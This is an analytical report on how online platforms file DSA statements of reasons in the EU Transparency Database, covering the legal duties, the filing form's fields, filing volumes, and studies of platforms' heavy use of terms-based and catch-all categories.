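# What Platforms' Statements of Reasons Show About Explaining Automated Decisions at Scale

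## What a statement of reasons is and why platforms publish them

A statement of reasons is the explanation that an online service must give a user in the European Union when it restricts the user's account or something the user posted. The duty comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, which sets rules for services that store or spread what other people upload, such as social networks, marketplaces, app stores and web hosts. Online platforms must also send a copy of each statement to the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 25 September 2023 the Commission has published these copies in a searchable Transparency Database.

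In one ordinary case, TikTok removed a video on 18 May 2026, the day the user posted it, in all 27 EU countries, Norway and Liechtenstein, and labelled the decision fully automated. The public copy of the statement reached the Commission at 20:45 UTC that evening. The DSA Transparency Database's *Statement of reason details* (2026) lists "Misinformation" as the rule TikTok cited. The explanation gives TikTok's general policy against misinformation that could cause significant harm, including hoaxes, misleading AI-generated content and harmful conspiracy theories. It ends by saying that TikTok used automated measures to detect the violation and make the decision. It does not identify what the video claimed or which of the listed kinds of falsehood TikTok took it for. TikTok also owed the user a separate notice, which outsiders cannot see.

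The DSA defines content moderation broadly, as anything a service does, by machine or by hand, to find and act on material that is illegal or breaks the service's own terms and conditions. This includes deleting a post, ranking it lower, cutting off the money it earns, and suspending the account behind it.

### What the user must be told

Article 17 of the DSA applies to every hosting service, meaning any service that stores information at a user's request, with no exemption for small firms. The service must give the affected user "a clear and specific statement of reasons" whenever it restricts the visibility of an item, stops payments, or suspends or ends the service or the account because it considers the content illegal or in breach of its terms. It must provide the statement no later than the day the restriction begins. The duty covers measures a user might never notice, such as "shadow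 banning", where a platform hides someone's posts from others without telling them, which the preamble lists as a restriction of visibility.

Article 17 does not apply where the service has no electronic contact details for the user, or where it is carrying out an authority's order against illegal content, which has a separate procedure under the DSA. It also excludes "deceptive high-volume commercial content", in effect spam from bots and fake accounts, so a good deal of routine moderation presumably requires no statement of reasons.

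Article 17(3) lists the minimum contents of a statement. The table sets them beside what TikTok filed publicly for the video.

| Article 17(3) requires | TikTok's public filing |
|---|---|
| (a) The type of restriction and, where relevant, its territory and duration | Removal of content; 27 EU countries, Norway and Liechtenstein; no duration |
| (b) The facts and circumstances behind the decision, including, where relevant, whether it followed a notice or the platform's own investigation | One sentence, citing "own-initiative investigations" |
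| (c) Any use of automated means, in detection or in the decision | Automated detection; "Fully automated" decision |
| (d) For allegedly illegal content, the legal ground and why the content is illegal on that ground | Not applicable |
| (e) For a breach of the terms, the contractual ground and why the content is incompatible with it | "Misinformation", then a summary of the policy |
| (f) The user's possibilities for redress | Absent from the public copy |

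Point (e) causes most of the difficulty because it requires both a reference to the rule and an explanation of why this content breaks it. TikTok supplied the rule. Whether a summary of the rule also counts as the explanation depends on how strictly one reads the next paragraph of the article.

That paragraph, Article 17(4), sets the standard of quality. The information must be clear, easy to understand and "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances". It must also reasonably allow the user to make effective use of the available routes of appeal. A statement could meet one of these requirements without meeting the other. A company that makes millions of decisions a day could argue that prepared text is all that is reasonably possible in its circumstances, and the legislators did not settle whether volume counts as a circumstance. The appeals requirement is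 harder to avoid, because someone who does not know what was wrong with a post has little basis for an appeal, regardless of how many decisions the company makes.

The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a civil rights group in Berlin, takes the strict reading in its *Complaint against TikTok Technology Limited*, addressed to the Irish media regulator. Drawing on German legal commentaries, GFF argues that a platform must state which aspect of the content it objects to, and that stock text with a general reference to the terms is not enough. GFF is arguing its own case and its reading is not binding, but it fits the sentence about appeals better than the lenient reading does.

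Many users have reason to appeal. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions about users' content or accounts in two years, a small fraction of the billions they made.

### What the platform must file in public

Article 24(5) adds a public reporting duty that covers fewer companies. It applies to online platforms, which are hosting services that also distribute stored content to the public at the user's request. They must submit their decisions and statements of reasons to the Commission "without undue delay" and without personal data. A cloud storage firm must therefore explain its decisions to its customers but doesn't have to submit them to the Commission. The same is true of platforms run by micro and small enterprises (under EU rules, firms with fewer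 than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover or assets), unless the Commission has designated the platform as very large.

The legislators did not define "undue delay" in hours. In the preamble, they asked for real-time updates where these are technically possible and proportionate to the platform's means. When the Commission consulted the public on the database, it asked how long the delay should be. ApTI, a Romanian digital rights group, filled in a questionnaire with options ranging from "no delay" to "less than once a week".

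The duty to file statements of reasons applied first to very large online platforms, and to other platforms from 17 February 2024. Very large online platforms are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, that the Commission has formally designated. They include TikTok, Facebook and Amazon, and the Commission added Roblox and Reddit in August 2026. Their extra duties include yearly assessments of the risks their services pose and independent audits, and the Commission itself can enforce the law against them. *Digital Services Act*, a running summary of the law by the legal scholar Peers (2026), gives the maximum fine as 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

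The public copy of a statement of reasons contains less than the private notice sent to the user, though in principle the two differ only in the removal of personal data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the database omits the redress options, on the ground that they matter only to the person addressed, and that it does not hold the moderated content. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) compares the Commission's filing template with Article 17(3) and finds that the missing redress information is the one notable gap. For outsiders, the missing content is probably the greater loss because, unlike the user, they cannot check a reason such as "Misinformation" against the video itself.

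Article 15 also requires platforms to publish a transparency report at least once a year, and very large platforms must publish one every six months. The report consists mainly of totals for notices and complaints received, items restricted and decisions reversed, so the removed video would appear only as part of a total. The report must also give indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of the platform's automated tools, which no individual statement contains. Formats used to vary widely. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* describes a common template that took effect on 1 July 2025, and dates the first harmonised reports to February 2026.

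### Why there is a public database

The legislators gave three aims for the database in recital 66 of the preamble: to ensure transparency, to enable scrutiny of platforms' moderation decisions, and to monitor the spread of illegal content online. Helping the individual user is instead the purpose of Article 17, which the legislators justified in recital 54 by the harm a restriction can do to the person affected, including to their freedom of expression.

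The two purposes call for different texts. A user needs detail about one post, while a researcher comparing millions of decisions needs uniform categories and can do without most of the detail. The ban on personal data also favors less detail, since a precise description of what somebody wrote can easily reveal who wrote it. A platform that writes one text for both readers therefore has good reasons to keep it general, apart from the cost of writing anything longer.

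Before the DSA, the public mostly saw only totals, and at first only those that companies chose to release. Google began publishing counts of government requests for user data and for the removal of content in 2010. Other large companies followed, and in time they also reported on how they enforced their own rules. In 2018 a group of civil society organisations and academics drew up the Santa Clara Principles, a set of non-binding recommendations that companies publish enforcement figures, notify each affected user with the reason, and offer an appeal.

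Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, known as the NetzDG, required large social networks to handle complaints about unlawful content within short deadlines and to give both the complainant and the user reasons for the decision. Networks that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish a report every six months. A 2019 EU regulation gave businesses that sell through marketplaces and app stores a right to reasons when the platform restricted or dropped them.

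The idea that platforms should give reasons predates 2022. Kaushal and colleagues describe the public record of individual decisions as the new element. Earlier reports gave aggregate figures for periods of six months or more, so outsiders had little detailed data to study. Under the DSA, they can download individual decisions and count them themselves.

### The scale of the filings

On 2 September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3,804,771,378 statements for the preceding 180 days, or about 21 million a day. They came from 367 active platforms, which had labelled 43% of the decisions as fully automated. The total changes as the 180-day window moves, and an earlier copy of the page showed 3,714,634,412 statements from 365 platforms. Kaushal and colleagues counted just over 131 million statements in ten days of November 2023, or about 13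 million a day, when only the very large platforms had to file.

Much of this volume concerns goods for sale. Google Shopping filed 52.2% of the statements in the 2023 sample. *EU DSA*, a website that recounts the Commission's data, likewise reports that a few marketplaces dominate the totals and that Google Shopping's delistings number hundreds of millions a month. On the Commission's front page, prohibited or unsafe products and consumer information failures rank second and third among the reported violations, behind a catch-all category for other breaches of a platform's terms. A seller with a delisted product is thus a more typical subject of a statement than the person who posted the TikTok video, although most public argument about moderation concerns speech.

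The Commission raised the quality of all this material with the very large platforms and search engines at a meeting on 2 December 2026, which national regulators also attended. The European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* lists the quality of the reported data among the topics, along with the labels for types of violation and inconsistencies in how the database and the transparency reports work in practice.

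Two other filings from the evening of 18 May illustrate the problem. Ten minutes before the Commission received the copy for the removed video, it received one for another TikTok removal under the misinformation rule, and that *Statement of reason details* (2026) in the DSA Transparency Database opens with the same sentences. About a minute after the video's copy, it received one for a text post that TikTok had removed as harassment following a report. TikTok labelled that decision "Not Automated", so presumably a person had read the post. Yet the explanation in the DSA Transparency Database's *Statement of reason details* (2026) again consists of general policy, with two sentences about reports added at the end. The lack of a human decision-maker therefore does not explain the general wording there.

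Three filings by one company on one evening are very weak evidence about the other 3.8 billion, but they help to separate two qualities of an explanation. An explanation is specific if it distinguishes the case from others decided under the same rule, and faithful if it names what actually produced the decision. TikTok's text for the video is not specific, and a reader of the public copy cannot tell whether it is faithful. A user might manage with an explanation that is weak in one respect, but it is hard to see how anyone could contest a decision, or check a platform's conduct, with explanations that lack both qualities. The DSA has shown that a law can make companies produce billions of explanations. After three years of filings, there is enough evidence to start answering whether a duty to explain every decision produces explanations that people can use.

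## How a moderation decision becomes a public record

A platform first records a moderation decision in its own systems, in its own format. To file the decision publicly, it has to translate that entry into the Commission's fields, remove any personal data and send the result to the database. The public record differs from both the platform's log and the notice the user received.

### From the platform's log to the database

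A month before the launch, CCIA Europe, a trade association of computer, communications and internet firms, complained that the translation was a heavy task and that companies had only weeks to prepare. Its letter, *EC Transparency Database for content moderation decisions* (2023), said they had to adjust their internal databases and map millions of daily decisions onto the Commission's fields. A platform presumably does the mapping once for each of its rules, and software then applies it to every decision under that rule. If staff pick the wrong category for a rule, the mistake will appear in every record that cites the rule.

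The platform is also legally responsible for removing personal data, although the Commission checks the database regularly and lets visitors report any they find. The risk is mainly in the free-text fields, where the platform writes in its own words instead of choosing fixed labels from a menu. CCIA Europe asked for at least eight weeks to adjust after the launch, partly so that companies could avoid submitting personal data by accident.

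To start filing, a platform registers, and the Digital Services Coordinator (the national regulator for the DSA) then contacts it about the set-up. After trial runs in a test environment, the platform can file through a web form or an API, which lets its software send data directly to the Commission's software. The form and the API use the same fields.

In August 2023, platforms could not upload statements in batches through the API. CCIA Europe objected that many services make hundreds or thousands of decisions a minute, and it also wanted a way to cover duplicate decisions with a single entry. According to the European Commission's technical page, *API and Schema*, a platform can now send up to 100 statements in one call, but every decision still gets its own record, even when several share the same text.

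Platforms file too many statements for people to check them. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), a study of what the record of a decision should contain, cites a count of 4,703,188,975 statements on the database's search page on 16 November 2026. The page covers the previous 180 days, so platforms were filing about 26 million statements a day, or 300 a second.

The Commission's software checks the form of each statement of reasons and rejects any that lack a mandatory field or contain a value outside the permitted list. If one statement in a batch fails, the software rejects them all, and the platform has to correct the error and resend the whole batch. When the software accepts a statement, it returns the full record with a permanent web address and the time of receipt.

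From the following day, anyone can search for the record, and it appears in the dashboard's totals and in a file of the day's submissions. The European Commission offers these daily files in a full and a light version. The light version omits the three longest text fields, so researchers who use it get the labels without the explanations.

### One record, field by field

The Commission's technical page includes a complete sample record for developers. In this invented case, a trusted flagger (an organisation officially recognised as a reporter of illegal content) notifies a platform of a video. The platform disables access to the video in three countries, stops payments to the user, and suspends the service and the account. The table shows every field the sample uses and when a platform has to fill it in.

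| Field | Value in the sample | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility restriction | Access to content disabled | At least one of the four restriction fields |
| Monetary restriction | Payments terminated | Same condition |
| Restriction of the service | Total suspension | Same condition |
| Restriction of the account | Suspended | Same condition |
| End date of monetary restriction | 8 August 2023 | Optional |
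| Account type | Business | Optional |
| Decision ground | Incompatible with the terms | Mandatory |
| Link to the rule | A dummy web address | Optional |
| Contractual ground | "incompatible content grounds" | Mandatory for a breach of terms |
| Why the content breaks the terms | "incompatible content explanation" | Mandatory for a breach of terms |
| Legal ground | "illegal content legal grounds" | Mandatory for illegal content |
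| Why the content is illegal | "illegal content explanation" | Mandatory for illegal content |
| Whether incompatible content is also illegal | Yes | Optional |
| Content type | Video, audio, synthetic media | Mandatory |
| Category | Cyber violence against women | Mandatory |
| Territory | Portugal, Spain, Germany | Mandatory |
| Content language | English | Optional |
| Date of the content | 8 August 2023 | Mandatory |
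| Product identifier | A barcode number | Optional |
| Start date of the decision | 8 August 2023 | Mandatory |
| Facts and circumstances | "facts about the decision" | Mandatory |
| Source | Trusted flagger | Mandatory |
| Automated detection | No | Mandatory |
| Automated decision | Partially automated | Mandatory |
| Platform's identifier for the statement | TK421 | Mandatory |

The sample uses 25 of the 35 fields on the page. The other ten are four boxes for explaining a choice of "other", three more end dates, the identity of whoever sent the notice, any additional categories, and a list of about 70 keywords, such as "Phishing".

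Read plainly, the page lists 11 of the 35 fields as mandatory in every case, 11 as mandatory under certain conditions and 13 as optional. The optional fields include the four end dates, which a platform leaves blank when a restriction is indefinite. Kaushal and colleagues examined the form in January 2024 and counted 33 content-related fields: 8 mandatory, 11 conditional, 8 optional and 6 of unclear status. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) counts 35 in the current version, as does Brandes. The older count may omit a field or two, such as the platform's own identifier.

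Parts of the documentation are still unclear. It lists the territory and the date of the content as required fields, but its sample error message for an empty submission omits both. According to a note on the "automated decision" field, only "Yes" or "No" is valid, but the field takes three other values instead.

A valid record must contain at least three pieces of text. The free-text field for facts and circumstances is mandatory in every case, and every decision must rest on one of two grounds, each of which makes two more text fields mandatory. Kaushal and colleagues thought the form left platforms a good deal of discretion, partly because only the first of these fields was mandatory in every case, but this slightly overstates the freedom.

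The published rules for these text fields cover only whether they are filled in and how long they are, not what they must contain. The limits are 5,000 characters for the facts, 2,000 for the explanation and 500 for the ground. In the sample, the three texts that apply are placeholders, and the documentation shows the software accepting them.

A statement of reasons can pass a check of its form without giving the required information. Brandes examined 25 statements from 25 platforms, and one had only "VIDE", French for "empty", in the mandatory field for the facts. In another, the platform wrote that the deciding team did not know the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision instead so that the statement would upload. These are odd cases from a small sample, so they don't show how common such entries are.

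In the sample, the platform gives a breach of its terms as the ground for its decision, but answers "Yes" to the optional question of whether the content was also illegal. A count of illegal content based only on decision grounds would miss this video. The software's reply in the documentation repeats the record but omits the two texts on illegality. If the live system does the same, the public would learn that the platform considered the video illegal, but not under which law.

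### How the Commission designed and revised the form

The European Commission consulted on the database from 20 June to 18 July 2023 and included software code for a draft version. Its *Summary report of the public consultation on the DSA Transparency Database* (2023) covers input from 48 stakeholders, 16 of them with obligations under the DSA. Samuel Groesch (2024), a communications researcher, had to file a formal request to get the individual replies. The Commission released about 30 documents within a month, including replies from Google, Apple and Wikimedia, but took until June 2025 to decide on the rest.

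The companies mainly complained that the Commission asked for too much information. According to CCIA Europe, the Commission presented a new version on 16 August 2023, less than two weeks before the DSA began to apply to the largest platforms, with more mandatory fields than the version companies had commented on. The association argued that Article 17 gave no basis for requiring platforms to report the type of content, its category, its posting date or whether a trusted flagger was involved. It even claimed that a platform would meet its duty by stating which of the four kinds of restriction it had imposed.

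That last claim seems to conflict with Article 17(3), which also requires the facts and the ground. The narrower complaint has some merit, since the article does not mention the type of content or its posting date, though it does require platforms to say, where relevant, whether a decision followed a notice. The Commission gave companies until 25 September to comply and kept the disputed fields, all four of which are mandatory today.

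The largest revision took effect on 1 July 2025, the same day as the common template for transparency reports. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect* (2025) gives consistency with the template as the reason for updating the database. The Commission added categories for consumer information infringements, cyber violence, and cyber violence against women. It renamed "Unsafe and/or illegal products" as "Unsafe, non-compliant or prohibited products", which includes legal goods that a marketplace bans. It also replaced the separate keywords for misinformation, disinformation and foreign interference with a single keyword.

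The Commission also dropped the categories "Pornography or sexualized content" and "Non-consensual behaviour", and turned "Scope of platform service" into a catch-all category, "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". The technical page now lists 16 categories. Ranucci and colleagues count 17, including another catch-all, "Not captured by any high-level category".

Older records keep their old labels, so counts that span July 2025 need careful interpretation. Ranucci and colleagues note that the keywords "Nudity" and "Adult sexual material" belong to the residual category for other breaches of the terms. A social network that kept removing the same pornography under the same rule could therefore show a sudden rise in "other" violations only because the label changed.

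Using the same labels does not make companies comparable. CCIA Europe's *Feedback on the Digital Services Act's Draft Implementing Act* (2024) asked for changes to the draft report templates to avoid misleading comparisons between services with different business models. The same caution applies to the database, where a marketplace removing a toaster listing and a social network deleting an insult each count as one statement.

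### What the public copy leaves out

The most serious omission from the public record is the moderated content itself, such as the TikTok misinformation video. Ranucci and colleagues attribute this omission to privacy and point out that it leaves the category as the main public indication of what kind of rule the platform enforced. The Commission directs researchers who need the content to a separate procedure under Article 40 of the DSA.

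The ban on personal data also means that statements do not identify the user. The form has an optional box for the type of account, business or private, but none for an account identifier. The code "TK421" identifies only the statement, and another statement about the same person would have a different code. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a hundred removals affected a hundred people or one, or connect an account's suspension with the removals that led up to it. Giving each account a pseudonym would make this possible, but it would also make users easier to identify.

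The public record has no field for redress information. Privacy does not explain this omission, since the address of a complaints form is usually the same for everyone. Brandes notes that the Commission's guide to the fields cites every point of Article 17(3) except the one on redress. The record also has no field for what happened afterwards, so the record itself does not show whether the platform reversed the decision on appeal.

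Brandes also tested the form as a whole against ten questions that Brandes thinks the record of any contestable decision should answer. The form has adequate fields for four of them: who decided, on what material, under which rule and with what effect. It partly covers what the platform was alleging and what the restriction does not establish. It has no field for why the matter was open to doubt, what must remain true for the restriction to stand, whether a reader could reach the same result from the record, or how to challenge it. The list is Brandes's own, and the form would do better against a less demanding one, but a person who disagreed with the decision would want the missing answers.

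Much of what the public record leaves out may be in the notice to the user. The notice has to include the redress options and can quote the post, and its reader already knows what the post said. In some respects, though, the notice may contain less than the public record. CCIA Europe pointed out that many of the database's fields are not part of the statement that Article 17 requires, so a user may never learn which of the Commission's categories the platform chose.

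A poor public record is some evidence, but not proof, that the user received a poor notice. Article 24(5) obliges platforms to submit the statements of reasons themselves, without the personal data, and a company that had already written a specific explanation would have little reason to replace it with a general one unless removing the personal details took more effort than using a standard text. At millions of decisions a day, that could be most of the time. Brandes did not examine the notices, and no study of the database alone can establish how good they are.

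### Whether the design defeats its purpose

Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Big data, small answers* that the design of the database itself obstructs its three official aims (transparency, scrutiny of decisions, and monitoring of illegal content). They criticise the form, the guidelines for filling it in and the means of access. In their view, the database lacks key data for scrutiny and monitoring, and they see grounds to doubt the consistency, reliability and validity of what platforms report.

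The form doesn't include the moderated content, so readers can't judge whether a decision was right. Nor can they use the statements to measure how widely illegal content spreads, because the form has no field for views and platforms file nothing about illegal content they miss. A rise in statements could mean that illegal content is spreading or that the platform has become better at removing it.

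Optional fields limit even basic transparency. Platforms may leave the language of the content blank, for example, and *Trading nuance for scale* (2025), another study of the database, lists the lack of language-specific data among its limitations. This makes it hard to find out whether platforms moderate Maltese less carefully than English.

Groesch and colleagues also ran exploratory regressions, which estimate how one variable changes with others, on 3.52 billion statements that major social media platforms had filed over 20 months. They looked at how severe the restrictions were, when platforms classified content as illegal and how fast they acted. Because of the quality of the data, they treat the results as a test of the database's usefulness and put little weight on them as evidence about the platforms. If so many records allow only such cautious use, that supports their argument.

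The Commission is only partly responsible for these problems. The legislators banned personal data from the submissions and required platforms to submit their reasons but not the posts. The Commission also had to build a database that could take in hundreds of statements a second, while the industry insisted that the Commission was already asking for more than the law allowed. These constraints explain the missing content and the reliance on menus fairly well. They are a weaker excuse for making the language field optional, leaving out redress information and having no field for reversals, since these details would reveal little about anyone and probably take little effort to fill in. Groesch and colleagues recommend reviewing the objectives as well as improving the database, which fits the view that part of the problem lies in the law.

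Ranucci and colleagues make a related criticism of the categories. A social network, a marketplace and an encyclopedia all have to choose from the same list, and they argue that the form is plausibly part of the reason platforms use catch-all labels so heavily. They recommend separate versions of the form for different types of service, with more mandatory fields. Separate versions would at least give each platform labels that suit its rules. More mandatory fields would help only if platforms filled them in properly, and one of the existing mandatory fields accepted the word "VIDE".

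## Which rule the platform says was broken

A platform filing a statement describes the rule in two separate fields. It uses the decision ground field to say whether the content was illegal or incompatible with its terms, and the category field to pick a subject, such as "Violence" or "Scams and/or fraud". Either ground can be combined with almost any category.

Ranucci and colleagues count 17 categories. Fourteen name a type of harmful or illegal content, and the other three are catch-all labels. Platforms use "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions" the most of those three.

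### The 99.8% finding

Kaushal and colleagues found that platforms cited their own terms in 99.8% of a sample of 131 million statements from November 2023. Platforms cited illegality in the other 0.2%, or 261,458 statements. Google Shopping, which filed more than half of the statements in the sample, cited illegality in five.

The 99.8% is a share of decision grounds, but later authors sometimes mistake it for the share of statements in the residual category. Ranucci and colleagues do this in their abstract and discussion, where they describe the 99.8% as a finding about catch-all labels. The two are easy to confuse because the residual category has "terms and conditions" in its name. If a platform removes a post under its own hate speech policy and files it under "Illegal or harmful speech", the statement counts toward the 99.8% but not toward the residual category. The European Commission's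 front page gives no percentage for that category.

A more recent figure for the share based on platforms' terms is similar. Agence Europe, a news agency that covers the EU, reported in February 2026 that the Commission put it at 99% for the first half of 2025. The Commission's comparison was slightly different, because it contrasted enforcement of the terms with removal of content reported as illegal. A platform can receive a report of illegal content and then remove it under its terms.

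*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined all 630 million statements from eight large social media platforms for the second half of 2025. Its counts imply that 99.1% of these statements were for actions that the platforms took on their own initiative under their terms. The total share of actions based on the terms must be at least that high, since some actions that follow a notice are also based on them.

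The table shows the contractual ground that each of five platforms cited most often in the 2023 sample.

| Platform | Share of all terms-based statements | Most common contractual ground | Share of the platform's terms-based statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping | 52.2% | Promotional overlay on image | 37% |
| TikTok | 17.1% | Harassment and bullying | 32.9% |
| Amazon | 10.8% | Section S1.1 of its agreement with sellers | 72.7% |
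| Facebook | 9.8% | Section 3.2 of its terms of service | 100% |
| Pinterest | 3.8% | Adult content | 87.4% |

The terms dominate partly because platforms enforce many rules that have no counterpart in law. Google Shopping's rule against promotional overlays on product images accounts for about 19% of the sample, and such an overlay probably wouldn't break any law.

Some terms-based statements do concern the law. Amazon cited a breach of Germany's packaging law as the contractual ground in 4.7% of its terms-based statements, and a breach of Germany's electrical equipment law in another 3.1%. These add up to about 1.1 million statements in ten days, four times as many as all platforms combined filed as illegal content. The 0.2% figure understates how often platforms, by their own account, enforce the law, but adding Amazon's statements would raise it only to about 1%.

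The statements about illegal content are no more consistent. X filed 18.7% of them, and the legal ground it cited most often was "NsfwAdultContent", which looks like an internal label for adult material rather than a law. AliExpress filed 66.2%, and its most common legal ground was "Illegal Content", though it also gave specific explanations, mostly in Chinese. Facebook cited section 3.2 of its terms in these statements too.

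### Why the terms are the easier ground

A platform can apply the same terms in every country, but laws vary. Holocaust denial, for example, is illegal in Germany but not everywhere. When YouTube cited a law in the 2023 sample, it also named the country, as in "Hate Speech Law - FR". Yet 89% of the restrictions in the sample covered the whole EU or the wider European Economic Area. A breach of the terms would justify a restriction that broad, but a breach of French law would not by itself justify removing a post in Poland.

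A platform that cites its terms also avoids the legal explanation that Article 17(3) requires for illegal content. A moderator, or software trained on the hate speech policy, can decide that a post violates that policy without reference to how French courts define the offence. Platforms' terms usually ban illegal content anyway, so the contractual ground is nearly always available. The form does not favour either ground, but company lawyers may prefer not to put on record that the service was hosting something illegal.

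Kaushal and colleagues see a paradox in platforms' preference for citing their own terms, though not a breach of the DSA. Legislators wanted what is illegal offline to be illegal online too, but platforms almost never say they removed something because it was illegal.

When platforms file illegal content under their terms, the statements become much less useful for monitoring it. TikTok filed about 22 million statements in the ten days of the sample and gave illegality as the ground in roughly 5,200. About 120 of those cited child sexual exploitation. TikTok probably removed far more such material and filed the rest under its terms. Anyone who used the decision ground to track illegal content on TikTok would mostly be measuring how the company classifies its removals.

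The same habits make the figures less useful in the dispute over whether the DSA suppresses lawful speech. ITIF's *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act*, a 2025 report by a technology policy think tank that is critical of the DSA, recommends requiring platforms to say whether they removed content for breaking the law or their terms. The form already has a mandatory field for this, but the answers reveal little. A 99% share of statements citing the terms does not prove that the law had no influence, because a platform can enforce a legal requirement through its terms, as Amazon did with German packaging law.

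### Content that breaks both the law and the terms

In the second half of 2025, Trujillo and colleagues found that Snapchat was the only one of the eight social media platforms to systematically use the optional field for stating whether content that broke the terms was also illegal. Snapchat answered "Yes" in 28.9% of its terms-based cases.

LinkedIn and Pinterest said that when content violates both the law and their policies, they report it under their terms. TikTok said it bases all its own-initiative actions on its terms, but it filed more than a hundred own-initiative statements on grounds of illegality. Facebook and Instagram were the main platforms to openly report own-initiative actions on those grounds.

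X stated that it does not act on its own initiative "on the basis of illegality". The statements it has filed in the database are all about illegal content and all attributed to notices, so its many removals under its own terms are missing. Someone who compared platforms by decision ground would conclude that all the content X removes is illegal, and that almost none of the content Pinterest removes is illegal.

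Trujillo and colleagues count platforms' failure to flag double breaches as a departure from the reporting instructions. That seems a little harsh, because the European Commission's technical page marks the field as optional. Making it mandatory would be an easy improvement. Snapchat has shown that a platform can fill it in routinely, though it filed only 2.45 million statements in those six months, compared with Facebook's 184 million.

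### Where the categories overlap

The category at least identifies the subject when the decision ground is uninformative, but many kinds of content fit several categories. Platforms can also add official sub-categories to a statement as optional keywords. *Illegal content*, a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, lists these sub-categories, and several of them cover nearly the same content.

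| Content | Categories with a matching sub-category |
|---|---|
| Incitement to hatred | "Cyber violence"; "Illegal or harmful speech"; "Violence"; also "Cyber violence against women" if women are the target |
| A product that the marketplace bans | "Unsafe, non-compliant or prohibited products"; the residual category |
| Material unsuitable for children | "Protection of minors"; the residual category |
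| A misleading product listing | "Scams and/or fraud"; "Consumer information infringements" |

Ranucci and colleagues point out that content the specific categories are meant to cover can also fit the residual category. They also think the residual category's keywords for nudity and adult material overlap with the category "Cyber violence". That example is weaker, because the nearest keywords under "Cyber violence" concern intimate material shared without consent.

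They argue more generally that anything a platform's terms prohibit is also a violation of those terms. A platform that has removed a fraudulent listing can truthfully choose either "Scams and/or fraud" or the residual "Other" category, and there is no official rule for choosing between them. The word "Other" suggests that the label is only for violations that fit nowhere else, but its sub-categories include banned goods and age limits, which do fit elsewhere.

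### Testing the categories against platforms' terms

Ranucci and colleagues also tested how well the categories describe platforms' own rules. In July 2026 they collected 480 documents from the Commission's database of terms and conditions, and kept 447 after removing purely procedural texts and those not in English. The documents came from 31 very large platforms and search engines, including social networks, marketplaces, adult sites and Wikipedia.

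They split the documents into passages of up to 8,000 characters and gave them to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model that was by then well behind the newest ones. The prompt contained the 17 categories, their sub-categories and 20 worked examples. For each passage, the model had to decide which category or categories applied and quote the text that supported each choice.

The model made 6,225 assignments. The main residual category received 1,330 of them (21.4%), more than any other, and was the only category to appear for all 31 services. The model often assigned it alongside a specific category, including scams (352 times) and intellectual property (313 times). The other two residual categories received 36 assignments combined. "Cyber violence against women" received 19, and in 18 of those cases the model also chose "Cyber violence", probably because platforms write their rules in gender-neutral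 language.

The validation was weak. One of the researchers, who had no legal training, labelled 75 passages without seeing the model's answers. The model had assigned at least one category to 60 of these, and the researcher found a relevant rule in only 37 of the 60. For the 14 specific categories, the model's precision (the share of its assignments that the researcher agreed with) was 0.298, or 17 of 57. Its recall (the share of the researcher's labels that the model also assigned) was 0.425. For the main residual category, precision was 0.12.

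The 21.4% is therefore better evidence of how readily this model assigned text to the catch-all than of how much of the platforms' terms belongs there. With only one annotator, readers cannot tell whether the model was wrong, the researcher was wrong or the categories are too vague to apply consistently. The pairings are also hard to interpret because a passage of 8,000 characters can contain several rules. Ranucci and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and give more weight to the overlap in the published list. They are right to, because anyone can confirm the overlap by reading the list.

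The study also compares types of service, but its text and table give different figures. Unsafe products make up 17.5% of the assignments for marketplaces and 0.2% for adult sites in the text, but 20.5% and 0.4% in the table. For civic discourse on Meta's services, the figures are 9.9% in the text and 15.6% in the table.

The table's percentages are based on the 4,859 assignments to specific categories. Adding the 1,366 residual assignments to that base would lower them, which could explain some of these gaps. It would not explain why consumer information on adult sites is 0.7% in the table but 1.8% in the text. The table is the safer source because its base is stated.

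The text and the table show the same broad contrasts but give different ratios. In the text, one category is some 87 times more common for one type of service than for another, which matches the text's figures for unsafe products. The table implies a ratio of about 50, and its figure for adult sites appears to rest on a single assignment.

The model found only two of the 14 specific categories in Wikipedia's nine documents, while the median service had 12. The model tended to assign too many categories, so it probably did not miss many. The list that Wikipedia has to use to report its decisions therefore mostly does not describe its rules.

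### Evasion or a poor list

Catch-all reporting is usually explained as platforms choosing vague labels to avoid scrutiny or save effort. Ranucci and colleagues suspect that the list of labels is also partly responsible, since a model with no legal exposure or compliance costs chose the catch-all more often than any other label. This is weak support because the model's precision was only 0.12. The model was also classifying terms and conditions, so it might well have favoured a label containing that phrase.

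The kinds of rules that platforms enforce are better evidence against the list of categories. Most of the categories describe harms, but platforms' terms also cover matters such as seller verification and who may open an account, which have no suitable category. Google Shopping's promotional overlays don't fit any of the harms either.

Since the list was revised in July 2025, the correct label for pornography has been the catch-all. Adult content accounted for 87.4% of Pinterest's terms-based statements in the 2023 sample. If that share has held, the catch-all was the correct label for most of the 169 million statements Pinterest filed in the second half of 2025.

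But platforms also relied on the catch-all category when pornography still had its own. ITIF examined the statements for one day in July 2024 and found that many platforms had chosen the catch-all, then called "Scope of platform service". ITIF left it out of its chart of categories because it revealed so little about which rule was broken.

TikTok apparently switched to this label almost overnight. A chart in *TikTok DSA Statement of Reasons*, a page by Checkstep, which sells moderation software, shows TikTok's statements moving from "Illegal or harmful speech" to "Scope of platform service" on 24 October 2023, a month after the database opened. Checkstep suggested that TikTok wanted to hide how much illegal or harmful speech it was removing. A more innocent possibility is that TikTok did not want to file breaches of its own rules under a label that begins with "Illegal". ITIF recommends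 splitting that category into illegal speech and harmful speech, which would remove this reason for avoiding it.

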